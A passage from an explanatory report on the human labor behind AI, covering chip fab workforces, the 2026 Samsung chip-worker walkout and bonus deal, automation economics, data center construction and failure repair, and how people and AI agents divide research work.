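People do more of the work by hand in the last step, server assembly. Machines solder the small components to circuit boards, but workers typically fit the boards into a rack and connect the cables and cooling hoses. This work is hard to automate because cables bend, connectors are hard to reach, and the layout changes with every new generation of chips. Phone assembly lines still use people for the same reasons.

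### Counting the people

TSMC divides its employees into four groups, and their growth in 2025 was very uneven.

| TSMC employees | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8,737 | 9,582 | +10% |
| Professionals | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10% |
| Assistant engineers and clerks | 10,207 | 11,368 | +11% |
| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |
| Total | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8% |

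Revenue grew by 32% in the same year, so TSMC earned far more per employee, though part of the increase came from a shift to more expensive chips. The number of technicians hardly changed, while the number of professionals, a group that includes engineers, grew by more than 4,000. This would fit with automation taking over much of the routine work and leaving the problem-solving to people, but TSMC was also developing new processes and preparing new fabs, which takes many engineers before production begins. A single year is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

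ASML had the equivalent of more than 44,000 full-time employees in 2025, including the service engineers it sends to fabs. Nvidia, which designs chips but has other companies make them, had about 36,000 employees at the start of 2025, roughly three quarters of them in research and development. SK Hynix had about 33,000 in mid-2025. Together the four companies employed about 200,000 people.

That total includes many people who have little to do with AI, since TSMC and ASML also serve makers of phones, cars and household appliances. It also leaves out many who are necessary. ASML has 5,100 suppliers. TSMC buys wafers, gases, chemicals and polishing materials from dozens of companies, and sends experts to some of them to train staff in quality control. More than 1,800 of the guards and other security personnel who protect TSMC's information work for outside firms. The figures also omit the builders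 of new fabs, the miners in Spruce Pine and the workers who assemble the servers.

Some suppliers are also hard to replace. ASML's machines contain magnets made with rare earth elements, and China restricted exports of some of these elements in 2025. ASML had been preparing since early 2024 and saw no serious effect on its customers before China suspended the restrictions for a year.

A shortage of trained workers is already limiting the chip industry's growth in the United States. t.media cites a forecast by Oxford Economics and the Semiconductor Industry Association that the industry will have about 67,000 unfilled jobs there by 2030. A third of the industry's American workers are 55 or older, whereas the average TSMC employee is 36. Shari Liss of the industry association SEMI says companies have the money and the demand to expand, but "without enough skilled workers, timelines keep slipping".

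## What happened when Samsung's chip workers walked out

Samsung Electronics is the world's largest maker of memory chips, and its foundry business makes chips designed by other companies. In April 2026 many of its chip workers skipped an eight-hour night shift while the machines stayed on, which put the company through the half of Cotra's removal test that takes away people. AI data centers had pushed up demand for memory, Samsung's profits had soared, and the workers wanted a larger share of those profits as bonuses.

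### One night shift

On 23 April, about 40,000 union members rallied at Samsung's chip complex in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, by the unions' count. Jin (2026), in *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*, reports that many of them then skipped the shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. According to the unions, production during that shift fell by 58.1% in the foundry business and 18.4% in memory. Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* has figures for each production line.

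| Site | Fall on memory lines | Fall on foundry lines |
|---|---|---|
| Hwaseong | 11.3% to 33.1% (three lines) | 67.8% (one line) |
| Pyeongtaek | 3.2% to 24.6% (five lines) | 42.7% (one line) |
| Giheung | none listed | 74.3% (one line) |
| All lines | 18.4% | 58.1% |

Even the least affected foundry line lost more than the worst affected memory line. Asia Business Daily attributes the gap to the kind of work. A memory plant makes large quantities of a few standard products and needs little attention once a line is stable. A foundry makes dozens or even hundreds of products for different customers, and skilled staff have to step in at more points. This is plausible, but a larger share of the foundry's workers may also have stayed away, and the figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

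Samsung declined to comment. Asia Business Daily attributes its numbers to industry sources, but its totals are identical to the unions', so they probably aren't an independent measurement. The unions were planning a much longer strike, so they had a reason to show that the first walkout had hurt Samsung.

### What the percentages measure

*Samsung strike could shake trust in chip supply chain, economist warns* (Jie, 2026) reports that the unions call their measure "moving". In a fab, a move usually means that a wafer has completed one step and can go on to the next. A wafer needs hundreds of moves before it contains any working chips, so a 58% fall in moves during one shift does not mean a 58% fall in chips.

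If a wafer needs 900 moves and takes 90 days, it averages ten moves a day, or 3.3 in an eight-hour shift. With a 58.1% fall in moves in one shift, the average wafer would miss about two moves and end up 4.6 hours behind schedule. On the memory lines, the delay would be about an hour and a half.

A fab with spare capacity can make up such a delay over the following days. If a fab's slowest group of machines already runs around the clock, the time is lost, but 4.6 hours is only about 0.05% of a year. Some wafers also have to reach the next step within a time limit, and an industry official told Asia Business Daily that they can suffer irreversible damage if they wait too long. Any wafers spoiled this way would add to the loss.

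The walkout only partly tested what happens when workers are removed. Many were absent that night, but others kept working, and the reports don't give the number of those due on shift who stayed away. The 82% of memory production that continued is therefore not a measure of what the machines could do alone. If the unions' figures are right, removing everyone for the same eight hours would presumably have cut the foundry's production by at least 58%.

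Eight hours is also too short for most of the trouble to develop. Suppose that each machine stops at random about once every 20 hours and nobody restarts it. Over an eight-hour shift, an average of 82% of the machines would be running, a loss of 18%, much like the one on Samsung's memory lines. After two days only 9% would still be running, and after a week practically none. A real fab would probably stop sooner, since every wafer needs many kinds of machine. The 20-hour figure is invented, but the example shows that a modest loss in one shift can be followed by a total loss within a week.

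### The threat of 18 days

The unions had announced a general strike from 21 May to 7 June 2026, and some 48,000 members planned to take part. Samsung's only previous general strike, a 25-day walkout in July 2024, drew 5,000 people. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Real Strike' Looms as Samsung Union Grows More Hardline*, the 2024 strike was largely symbolic and relied heavily on workers taking annual leave.

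Song Heon-jae, an economist at the University of Seoul, estimated that a shutdown of the chip plants would cost about 1 trillion won ($677 million) a day, and that a long strike could take as much as 10 trillion won off the chip business's operating profit. (Jie also quotes a loss of "tens of billions of won" per minute, but Song probably meant per hour, since 1 trillion won a day is about 0.7 billion a minute, or 42 billion an hour.) Song was more worried that customers such as Nvidia and AMD might switch to other suppliers. They would be hard to win back because testing a new manufacturing process takes so much time and money.

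### The people a fab needs even when it makes nothing

Samsung asked the Suwon District Court for an injunction. South Korean labor law requires some work to continue during a strike. This includes running safety equipment and what English-language reports call "security work", which means preventing damage to equipment and the spoilage of materials and products.

Samsung argued that about 7,000 of the roughly 78,000 people in its chip division, or 9%, had to work as normal. It later told the union it needed 7,087 people a day, 2,396 for safety work and 4,691 for security work, according to The Financial News' *Samsung Electronics tells union that 7,087 essential workers would be needed* (2026). The union's lawyers said both sides agreed that such work was needed and disagreed only about its scope and the number of people, Asia Business Daily (2026) reported. The lawyers thought the lower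 staffing used on weekends and holidays would be enough.

Protecting a fab takes fewer people than running it because much of the usual work can wait. If an etching machine breaks down during a strike, technicians can make it safe and repair it later. Engineers can stop looking for the cause of a low yield, and nobody has to prepare the machines for a new product. But the drains, the fire protection and the fans that draw off toxic gases have to keep working. Samsung based part of its case on the hazardous chemicals in its plants, according to The Financial News' *Industrial Protection vs. Labor Rights* (2026).

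The wafers already in production probably explain why the number is still in the thousands. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day and takes 90 days to finish each one has about 90,000 unfinished wafers at any time. Even if the fab stops starting new wafers, staff have to bring each unfinished one to a step where it can safely wait, and some machines have to keep working until then. A fab with nobody in it could lose months of work, whereas a 72-hour boiler can lock itself out and cool down.

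On 18 May the court partly granted Samsung's request. It accepted the company's list of safety equipment, including exhaust and drainage systems, and ordered the unions to keep up the maintenance of that equipment and the security work at the usual level. Each union would have to pay 100 million won (about $67,000) for every day it broke the order, and its leaders 10 million won each, according to Asia Business Daily's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action*. The court banned the larger union from occupying the plants but rejected Samsung's request for a ban on urging colleagues to strike.

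The judges defined "usual" as the staffing of ordinary weekdays or weekends and holidays but did not set a number of workers, and both sides read this in their own favor. In Kim's *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling* (2026), the union says it could comply with fewer than 7,000 people and that the order "does not hinder the industrial action at all". Samsung's law firm said this reading contradicted the ruling, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung union to press ahead with strike despite injunction, risk of fines*. In The Financial News' *Although Samsung Electronics Won the Ruling, the Fire Still Smolders* (2026), a former judge warned that if Samsung asked for 7,000 people, the union sent 6,900 and an accident happened, the union would be held responsible.

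Samsung had a reason to overstate the number, and the union had a reason to understate it. The strike never took place, so neither figure was tested in practice. The order limited the workers' leverage to stopping production. They could not threaten to let unfinished chips spoil.

### The settlement

Government mediators helped the two sides reach a deal on 20 May, barely an hour before the strike was due to begin. The unions had demanded 15% of operating profit for bonuses and the removal of a cap that limited performance pay to 50% of annual salary. Reuters' *Samsung shares soar as strike averted* (2026) and Quartz report the main terms:

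- Samsung sets aside 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit for a special bonus and pays it in company shares.
- Employees can keep a third of the shares at once, a third after a year and the rest after two years.
- The special bonus depends on the division earning more than 200 trillion won ($133 billion) a year from 2026 to 2028, and more than 100 trillion won a year from 2029 to 2035.
- A separate cash bonus keeps the cap of 50% of salary.

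The deal also raised wages by an average of 6.2%, according to *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026). A union source told Reuters that a memory worker with a base salary of 80 million won could expect about 626 million won ($416,000) in bonuses for 2026, nearly eight times the salary. Of the 62,616 members who voted, 73.7% approved the deal, but only 21.1% did in the union whose members mostly work outside the chip business.

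The threat of a strike probably improved these terms, but Samsung had other reasons to pay. Its first-quarter operating profit was about 750% higher than a year earlier. According to Samsung's union, SK Hynix, which competes for the same engineers, had paid bonuses more than three times as large as Samsung's the year before. The government also wanted a deal, because Samsung accounts for about a quarter of South Korea's exports. Samsung's shares rose nearly 8% the next morning, although the main Korean stock index rose by about as much.

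### Why automation can raise a worker's value

In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb offer part of an explanation for how people in such automated factories could obtain bonuses this large. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Michael Kremer used it in a 1993 paper about production in which one bad step can ruin everything else. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a cook who follows only most of a recipe.

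In an O-ring model, the qualities of the tasks multiply. A worker has limited time to divide among the tasks, so when a machine takes over one, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

Suppose a product requires three tasks and the worker has three hours. The quality of each task equals the hours the worker spends on it, and output is the three qualities multiplied together. With an hour for each task, output is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Now suppose a machine can do any of the tasks at quality 1. If it takes over one task, the worker can spend 1.5 hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If it takes over two, the worker can spend all three hours on the last one, and output is 1 × 1 × 3 = 3. If it takes over all three, output drops back to 1.

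The table adds two better machines, of quality 2 and quality 4.

| Tasks automated | Hours per remaining task | Output, machine quality 1 | Output, machine quality 2 | Output, machine quality 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| All three | none left | 1 | 8 | 64 |

If m is the quality of the machine, output is 3m² with a worker on the last task and m³ without one, so automating that task raises output only when m is greater than 3. Until then, the worker adds 3m² − m³, which is 2 units when m is 1 and 4 units when m is 2. As the machine improves further, this contribution shrinks, reaching zero when m is 3, even though the worker is as skilled as before.

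By Cotra's definitions, the machines reach adequacy as soon as they can do all three tasks at any quality above zero. At quality 1, removing either the worker or the machines cuts output from 3 to 1, so the machines are past parity at any higher quality. They reach supremacy above quality 3. Between quality 1 and quality 2, losing the machines already reduces output more than losing the worker does, but the worker's contribution still grows as the machines improve.

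In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes how much a firm gains by automating the others, and firms may have to automate several at once even if the machines improve gradually. Partial automation can raise workers' income because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb argue that when tasks depend on one another, the usual forecasts, which add up the tasks a machine could do, exaggerate how many people will lose their work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a different model with a related result. In that model, better AI may save a firm little or nothing until it crosses a threshold, after which the firm reorganizes the work abruptly.

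The model fits a fab fairly well, because a technician who gets an important machine running again saves the output of everything that depends on it.

But the model explains how much value a worker adds, which may differ greatly from the worker's pay. If one technician resigns, Samsung can hire another or ask colleagues to cover. Samsung has much more to lose when tens of thousands threaten to leave together, so a union can bargain for value that its members could not claim individually.

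O-ring automation also can't explain why the bonuses grew so much in a single year, because the fabs can't have become several times more automated in that time. High demand for memory is a better explanation. Workers gain more leverage from stopping a small part of a very profitable business than a large part of a less profitable one. The foundry lost three times as large a share of its production that night as the memory business did, but the 626-million-won bonus given as an example was for a memory worker. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung Union Courts Non-Memory Staff to Regain Majority Amid Pushback* that in September the largest union was trying to placate employees in the foundry and other non-memory divisions.

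### Fabs without people by 2030

Three weeks after the vote, the Korean newspaper ETNews reported on a Samsung system called the Data Sharing Eco Platform, which more than 60 companies, mainly equipment suppliers, had joined. Samsung used to keep most of its process data to itself for security reasons, but now shares some of it with these companies for joint analysis and use in AI models. The article, *삼성전자, 소부장 협력사와 데이터 공유 생태계 만든다* (2026) ("Samsung creates a data-sharing ecosystem with its suppliers"), lists better defect detection, steadier yields and higher productivity as the immediate goals, and "100% unmanned" fabs by 2030 as the final goal.

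Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, linked this to the dispute. The Taiwanese site TechNews gave a similar reading in its headline, *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子* (2026) ("No longer letting union strikes grab it by the throat"). Saleem's description of the platform comes from ETNews, but the motive is Saleem's interpretation. Saleem also mentions a practical benefit, which is that suppliers can diagnose a faulty machine from its data instead of having to send a technician.

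Samsung was planning unmanned chip plants before the dispute began. It started building unmanned lines for chip packaging in June 2023, and an executive said that year that all its packaging plants would be unmanned by 2030, according to Tsai, in *Samsung automating semiconductor packaging, doubling efficiency*. In January 2024, six months before Samsung's first general strike, SemiMedia's *Samsung plans to achieve full automation in fabs by 2030* reported the same target for the fabs. Shilov, in *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*, describes one of the steps, which is to use sensors to monitor the plasma, an electrically charged gas that etches and coats the wafers, so that software can keep it even. Samsung (2026) announced on 1 March, before the rally, that all its factories would be "AI-driven" by 2030, but did not say that they would be unmanned.

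The dispute may have given managers another reason to hurry, but the target year has not moved since January 2024. The bonus deal also gives Samsung less reason to cut staff than it might seem to, because the special bonus is a fixed share of profit. If the chip division earns 300 trillion won in a year, the pool is 31.5 trillion, or about 400 million won each for 78,000 people. With half as many people, the pool would be the same size and the average share would double. Samsung would still save on wages and cash bonuses. It would also face fewer potential strikers in the next negotiation, which is the best argument for Saleem's reading.

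Production lines described as "unmanned" can still need people. Samsung reported 85% less manufacturing labor and 90% fewer equipment failures on the packaging lines it had converted by 2023, about a fifth of the total. Operators from those lines moved to a control center, where they manage the equipment and watch for anything abnormal. They can still strike, but a smaller group would find it harder to put pressure on the company, and managers could cover for them more easily.

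The fabs will be harder to convert. Samsung has set up a robotics team for its chip plants, and Wang (2026) expects it to start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers (*Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). ETNews reported in November that Samsung plans to choose partner companies by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put the first robots to work in 2028 (*삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, 2026, "Samsung sets up a robot team for 'unmanned chip factories'").

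That leaves two years between the first robots and a fab with no people. In the three-task example, this is when only the last task still needs people, and those who do it are worth the most. Samsung could meet its target for automating wafer carrying and inspection and still need technicians to fix a broken vacuum pump. It is probably safer to read 2030 as the date for much smaller crews rather than none.

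The workers' leverage may decline sooner as they divide among more unions. By September the largest union had lost its majority, and in November labor officials said that a sixth union was forming at Samsung after reported divisions among members, according to Yonhap's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026). A walkout by one of six unions would leave many more people at work than the April rally did.

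### Workers at other bottlenecks

People who never enter a fab can also hold up chip production. Chen (2026) reports in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* that South Korean drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete went on strike in June 2026, disrupting construction at major chip sites, including new fabs for Samsung and SK Hynix. Fresh concrete sets within hours, so builders can't stockpile it the way chipmakers stockpile quartz. The strike delayed fabs that would make more chips later but didn't reduce output from existing ones, and companies may find such a loss easier to bear in the short run.

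Other unions have used their leverage to limit automation, which would help them keep that leverage. In January 2026 the union at the carmaker Hyundai declared that no humanoid robot could enter the company's workplaces without an agreement between the union and management. Hyundai plans to use the robots first at its plant in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union has no such say.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts closed the ports for three days in October 2024. The following February, they ratified a six-year contract that bars fully automated equipment and ties some new semi-automated cranes to guaranteed jobs. These protections expire in September 2030 unless the dockworkers can negotiate them again. Such limits suit ports because a shipping company can't easily move New York's harbor, whereas Hyundai can choose which of its plants gets the robots. The reported terms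 of Samsung's deal cover pay and put no limit on automation.

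## Who builds and repairs data centers

Most of the labor at a new data center ends when the building is finished, like the work of the concrete drivers whose strike held up South Korea's new fabs. Thousands of people build the center, but only a few hundred run it afterward. They always have something to fix, because among tens of thousands of chips some part fails nearly every day.

### Thousands to build, hundreds to run

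The first campus of Stargate, a program to build data centers for OpenAI, is in Abilene, Texas. Up to 9,000 people have worked on the site, and by June 2026 they had put in nearly 20 million hours, according to *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (2026) by Oracle's Souders. The developer, Crusoe, has committed to 357 full-time jobs after construction, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate's First AI Data Center in Texas*, though Construction Owners puts the number at about 300. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the original guarantee was 57 jobs, although Crusoe already expected more than 100.

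The table compares Abilene with other campuses. Abilene's capacity figure comes from TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, the Richland Parish figures from Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, and the last three rows from Skinner's *How many jobs do data centers create?* (2026).

| Campus | Planned capacity | Construction workers | Permanent jobs | Permanent jobs per megawatt |
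|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas (Stargate) | 1,200 MW | Up to 9,000 | 357 | 0.3 |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana (Meta) | 5,000 MW | 7,500 | About 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Pecos, Texas (Microsoft) | 2,000 MW | Over 6,000 | "Hundreds" | – |
| El Paso, Texas (Meta) | – | Over 4,000 | Over 300 | – |
| Northwest Louisiana (Amazon) | – | 2,250 | 750 | – |

At 2,000 hours a year, the work at Abilene so far adds up to almost 10,000 person-years. That is as much as 357 people would do in 28 years, which is longer than the 20 or so years over which owners usually write off a data center building. The 357 probably don't include visiting engineers from the equipment makers or the staff of the local utility, so the comparison slightly understates the labor needed to operate the site.

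Nearly all of these figures are company promises. Meta expects to reach 1,000 permanent jobs in Richland Parish only by 2036, according to KPEL. In August 2026, Louisiana's regulators rejected a judge's recommendation and let Meta keep its actual job and electricity figures confidential, Mahoney reports in *Meta's Data Center Will Be the Biggest in the U.S* (2026).

### Electricians, pipefitters and line workers

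Angel Velasquez, a pipefitter at Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, works from 6:00 a.m. to 4:30 p.m., six days a week. He runs a crew and teaches newcomers a trade that took him nearly two decades to learn, according to Oracle's *The work came home* (2026). More than 2,700 people had worked there by September, including welders, plumbers, electricians and heavy-equipment operators. AI data centers need a lot of pipe because many of the newest chips run too hot for air cooling alone.

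Goldman Sachs estimates that the kinds of construction exposed to data centers have 319,000 more jobs than they would have if they had followed the general construction trend since 2022, up from its estimate of 212,000 in June. Lichtenberg, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), cautions that this is not a count of workers on data center sites, and that the work ends when the building is finished.

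*GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tries to work out whether the United States has enough skilled workers to build data centers and their power supply. It assumes about 5 person-years of work per megawatt of data center, 6 per megawatt of new power generation and 0.05 per megawatt for transmission, which is the line workers' part. Building a 1,000 MW campus would take 5,000 person-years, and electricians would do nearly a fifth of that work, at 1,800 hours per megawatt.

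CSIS considered three scenarios for AI investment up to 2030. If the boom fizzled like the dot-com boom, the United States would need 63,000 more skilled workers than it otherwise would. It would need over 100,000 more if AI spread like the personal computer, and about 140,000 more if AI spread like electricity. The lowest scenario already looks out of date. It assumed investment would peak in 2025, but US spending on data center construction in the first five months of 2026 was more than four times the amount in the same months of 2025, according to ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight*.

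The assumption of 5 person-years may also be too low. It gives 6,000 person-years for Abilene, which had used almost 10,000 before it was finished. Part of the difference could be because Oracle counts everyone on the site while CSIS counts skilled trades, and because Abilene has its own power plant.

Higher pay can't quickly produce more electricians, because an apprenticeship takes four to five years. It can even make training harder. CSIS found that electricians with data center experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year, while apprenticeship instructors often earn $50,000 to $70,000. An average of 481,000 construction workers were unemployed in the United States in 2025, yet more than 60% of data center companies had trouble filling jobs, according to ThinkSet's *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). Commissioning managers, who make sure all the systems work together before the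 building opens, are among the hardest people to find.

A shortage of electricians doesn't necessarily stop work on data centers. Data center owners can usually outbid a hospital or a city water department for the same crew, so some of the delay will fall on other projects.

### Power plants on the campus

Some AI companies build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Based on CSIS's figures, a 1,000 MW campus takes 5,000 person-years to build, or 11,000 if it also needs 1,000 MW of new generation.

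Running the plant adds far fewer people, since a large gas-fired station typically has a few dozen staff. Crusoe listed turbine plant operators among the first jobs at Abilene, alongside data center technicians and maintenance workers. In Richland Parish, the utility Entergy is to build seven gas plants under an agreement with Meta, so the plants' operators would presumably work for Entergy and not count toward Meta's 1,000 jobs. On-site power therefore changes the skills a campus needs more than the size of its staff. A technician who replaces computer parts can't repair a failed turbine, so the campus also needs turbine mechanics.

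### What breaks

*MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that chips use to exchange data, gives the example of a cluster with 100,000 network links. If each link fails once in five years on average, the cluster has a failure about every 26 minutes. Real links can be much more reliable. At Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, 100,000 links would have a failure about every 13 hours.

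Links are only one of many parts that can fail, and a single failure can stop an entire AI training run. Thousands of accelerators each do part of a calculation and then combine the results, so if one stops, the others have to wait. The software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and after a failure the whole job restarts from the last one.

Meta's training of Llama 3, described in 2024, is the best-known example. The job ran on up to 16,384 accelerators and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, almost eight a day. Meta wrote that only three needed significant manual intervention and that automation handled the rest.

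Those three are the cases in which people had to work hard to restart the training, and they don't include repairs. In many of the other cases, the software could switch from the faulty server to another and continue training, but the broken server was still in the rack.

Some interruptions need no repair. According to *Leto* (2026), 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance cleared when the job restarted on the same hardware, as did 73% of failures in a study of 256 accelerators. The others needed at least a reset, and some needed a new part.

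Meta has since published the causes of 678 interruptions in a job on about 32,000 accelerators. The shares below come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The remedies are typical ones, not a record of what Meta did each time.

| Cause | Share | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator's high-bandwidth memory | 22.9% | Restart; replace the accelerator if the errors continue, since the memory is part of it |
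| Devices on the server's internal connections | 18.0% | Update their software, reseat or replace them |
| Software bugs and operating system faults | 12.9% | Reboot; engineers correct the code |
| Communication timeouts | 9.0% | Find the chip that the others are waiting for |
| Accelerator's computing circuits | 7.4% | Replace the accelerator |
| Wrong results without an error message | 5.5% | Engineers search for the faulty server |
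| Network switches and cables | 5.3% | Clean, reseat or replace them |
| Storage drives | 4.4% | Replace them |
| Cooling | 0.3% | Repair the fan, pump or leak |
| Maintenance, reboots and others | 14.3% | Varies |

Cooling hardly appears, and power equipment doesn't appear at all. This is partly because data centers have spare pumps and backup power, and partly because electricians and cooling technicians service the equipment before it fails. Cooling and power failures are rarer than memory errors but can shut down a whole room of servers.

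### From an alarm to a technician

Suppose an accelerator in a big training job comes slightly loose from its connector and stops responding. The steps below combine descriptions from Meta and Google.

1. **Detection.** The other accelerators wait, and the job hangs. Meta's diagnostic software collects data from all of them every 5 to 20 seconds and needs less than 5 seconds to work out which one is holding up the rest. When engineers caused about 1,500 failures on purpose, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.
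2. **Restart.** Software takes the server out of the job and puts a spare in its place. Every machine loads the last checkpoint, and training resumes. With about 100,000 accelerators this takes up to 10 minutes. Nobody has touched the faulty server yet.
3. **Diagnosis.** The server goes through many hours of stress tests. At Google, an AI system then studies the results together with a map of how the parts connect, and picks the likely culprit from more than 100 replaceable parts. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) describe it in *HardwareDx*.
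4. **Repair.** The system tells a technician what to do. Here it would be to pull the accelerator out and push it back in, called reseating, which is enough to fix many failures.
5. **Retest.** The server repeats the tests. If it fails, the technician gets a new instruction, and after too many rounds expert technicians take over the diagnosis.

Companies can be strict about putting a repaired server back into use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours for each repaired server. *Guard* (2026) reports that on another cluster, a person marked a server for replacement if it came back with problems three times in a week.

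The software can restart a job only while there are spare servers. *AIReSim* (2026) notes that if they run out, the job stalls until servers come back from repair. The software therefore gives technicians more time to make repairs but doesn't replace them.

The hardest failures are those that trigger no alarm. In Meta's 32,000-accelerator job, 37 interruptions came from wrong numbers that the hardware had not reported as errors. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and each search took several hours to several days. In one case the only clue was a sudden jump in 32 neighboring values out of the model's two trillion.

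### Are newer systems more reliable?

Companies' failure figures are hard to compare because some companies count only interrupted jobs and others count every fault. The table converts the figures to a common rate, assuming eight accelerators per server for Meta's second job.

| System | Accelerators | Failures per day | Per 1,000 accelerators per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 7.8 | 0.5 |
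| Meta, later job (2026 paper) | About 32,000 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Meta, larger cluster (2026 paper) | About 100,000 | 80 | 0.8 |
| South Korean cluster (late 2025) | 504 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Microsoft, early use of a new accelerator (2025) | Over 1,600 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

The South Korean row comes from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), and the Microsoft row from Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025). Reliability has not improved steadily from one generation of accelerators to the next. Meta made its accelerators fail less often by fixing particular faults and quickly removing faulty units, but then memory became the main problem. Nvidia's H100 has 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as the older A100, perhaps because it has at least twice as much memory. Microsoft's high rate suggests that engineers need time to learn how each new type of accelerator fails.

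Companies have made clearer progress in recovering from failures. At Microsoft, the time to return a faulty server to use fell from 116 hours to 12, and the time to restart a job fell from 2.5 hours to under 10 minutes. Google's diagnosis system cut downtime by 18.3% on machines with GPUs and 16.1% on those with its own accelerators. In the South Korean cluster, automatic restarts had a median downtime of 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for manual ones. That comparison includes only 12 series of automatic attempts.

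Very large clusters need this progress just to keep their useful training time from falling. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, Meta's cluster would train for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time. Meta divided the accelerators into groups so that the others can keep training while one recovers. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%, but it did not reduce the number of servers waiting for a technician.

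### Worn out or out of date

Owners usually expect AI chips to last four to six years. They write off buildings over about 20 years, and power equipment often over 25 or more, according to *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026). These are financial estimates, and a chip can still work after its owner has written it off.

A chip reaches the end of its life when heat and use wear out its circuits and connections, or when it becomes obsolete because a newer chip does the same work more cheaply. If a campus can draw at most 1,000 MW and new chips do three times as much work per unit of electricity, the owner could triple the campus's output by replacing chips that still work. Nvidia brings out a new design every year, so owners often have a reason to replace working chips.

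But older chips can still earn money on less demanding jobs. Lee and Greenbaum note that rents for Nvidia's A100 and H100 remain high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more, though a general shortage of chips may be keeping those rents up. Chips also become obsolete only if someone makes better ones, so if chip factories stopped production, owners would have good reason to run their old chips until they broke.

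Some data centers designed less than two years ago may not have enough power and cooling for the next chips. Even if a building lasts its full 20 years, chips that last five would need three complete replacements. Each time, people would have to replace tens of thousands of heavy, cabled machines, so the difference between the work of building a data center and the work of running one is smaller than the job announcements suggest.

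### Robots among the racks

Robots already do a few data center jobs. For decades, robotic arms have fetched backup tapes from numbered slots, an easy task because every cartridge has the same shape. The company Novva has used four-legged Boston Dynamics robots to patrol a data center in Utah and check temperatures, which doesn't require them to handle anything. Microsoft researchers have worked on robots for the harder job of cleaning and replacing the small plug-in devices that send data through optical fiber.

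Many failures can be fixed just by reseating a part, so a robot that could do only that would be useful. It would have to reach one part among a hundred without disturbing the cables and cooling hoses around it. In Google's repair process, as Wen and colleagues described it in November 2026, a technician still does this job.

Server assembly involves much the same movements, but engineers can arrange the factory to suit the robot. Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, announced in 2025 that it would use humanoid robots at a new AI server factory in Houston. The plan does not yet show whether the robots can fit cables as fast as a person.

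Saving wages is a weak reason to automate the last few hundred jobs on a campus. Abilene's 357 permanent workers would cost about $36 million a year at $100,000 each. A 1,200 MW campus costs $18 billion, excluding chips, at the $15 million per megawatt that Lee and Greenbaum assume. A robot that got servers running again a few hours sooner could be worth more to the owner than one that only replaced a technician.

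## How much of AI software and research is still done by people

Once a data center is running, people or machines still have to write its software and find ways to train better models. People used to do nearly all of this work, but AI agents now do much of it at the companies that build AI. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies sell agents, so they have a reason to present them as capable, but they also publish some less flattering results.

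### From an idea to a new model

A new model starts with many small experiments. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn more from the same text if it saw the hardest passages last. Someone has to decide whether this is worth testing, design the experiment, write the code, train a few small models and compare them. If the change also helps larger models, the company can include it in its next big training run, which may use thousands of accelerators for weeks. The model then gets further training on examples and ratings, some of which come from people.

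The table shows roughly how people and AI divided this work at the leading companies in late 2026.

| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Proposing experiments | Suggests next steps; can plan a whole study if the problem and the scoring are fixed | Supply many of the important ideas, choose what to try |
| Writing code | Most of it | Say what the code should do, step in when an agent goes wrong |
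| Running and watching training | Much of the monitoring and troubleshooting | Handle what agents can't fix, decide whether to scale up or stop |
| Reviewing code | Checks for bugs and security flaws | Review changes, often with a backlog |
| Judging results | Analyzes data, with weak judgment of what matters | Decide which results to trust |
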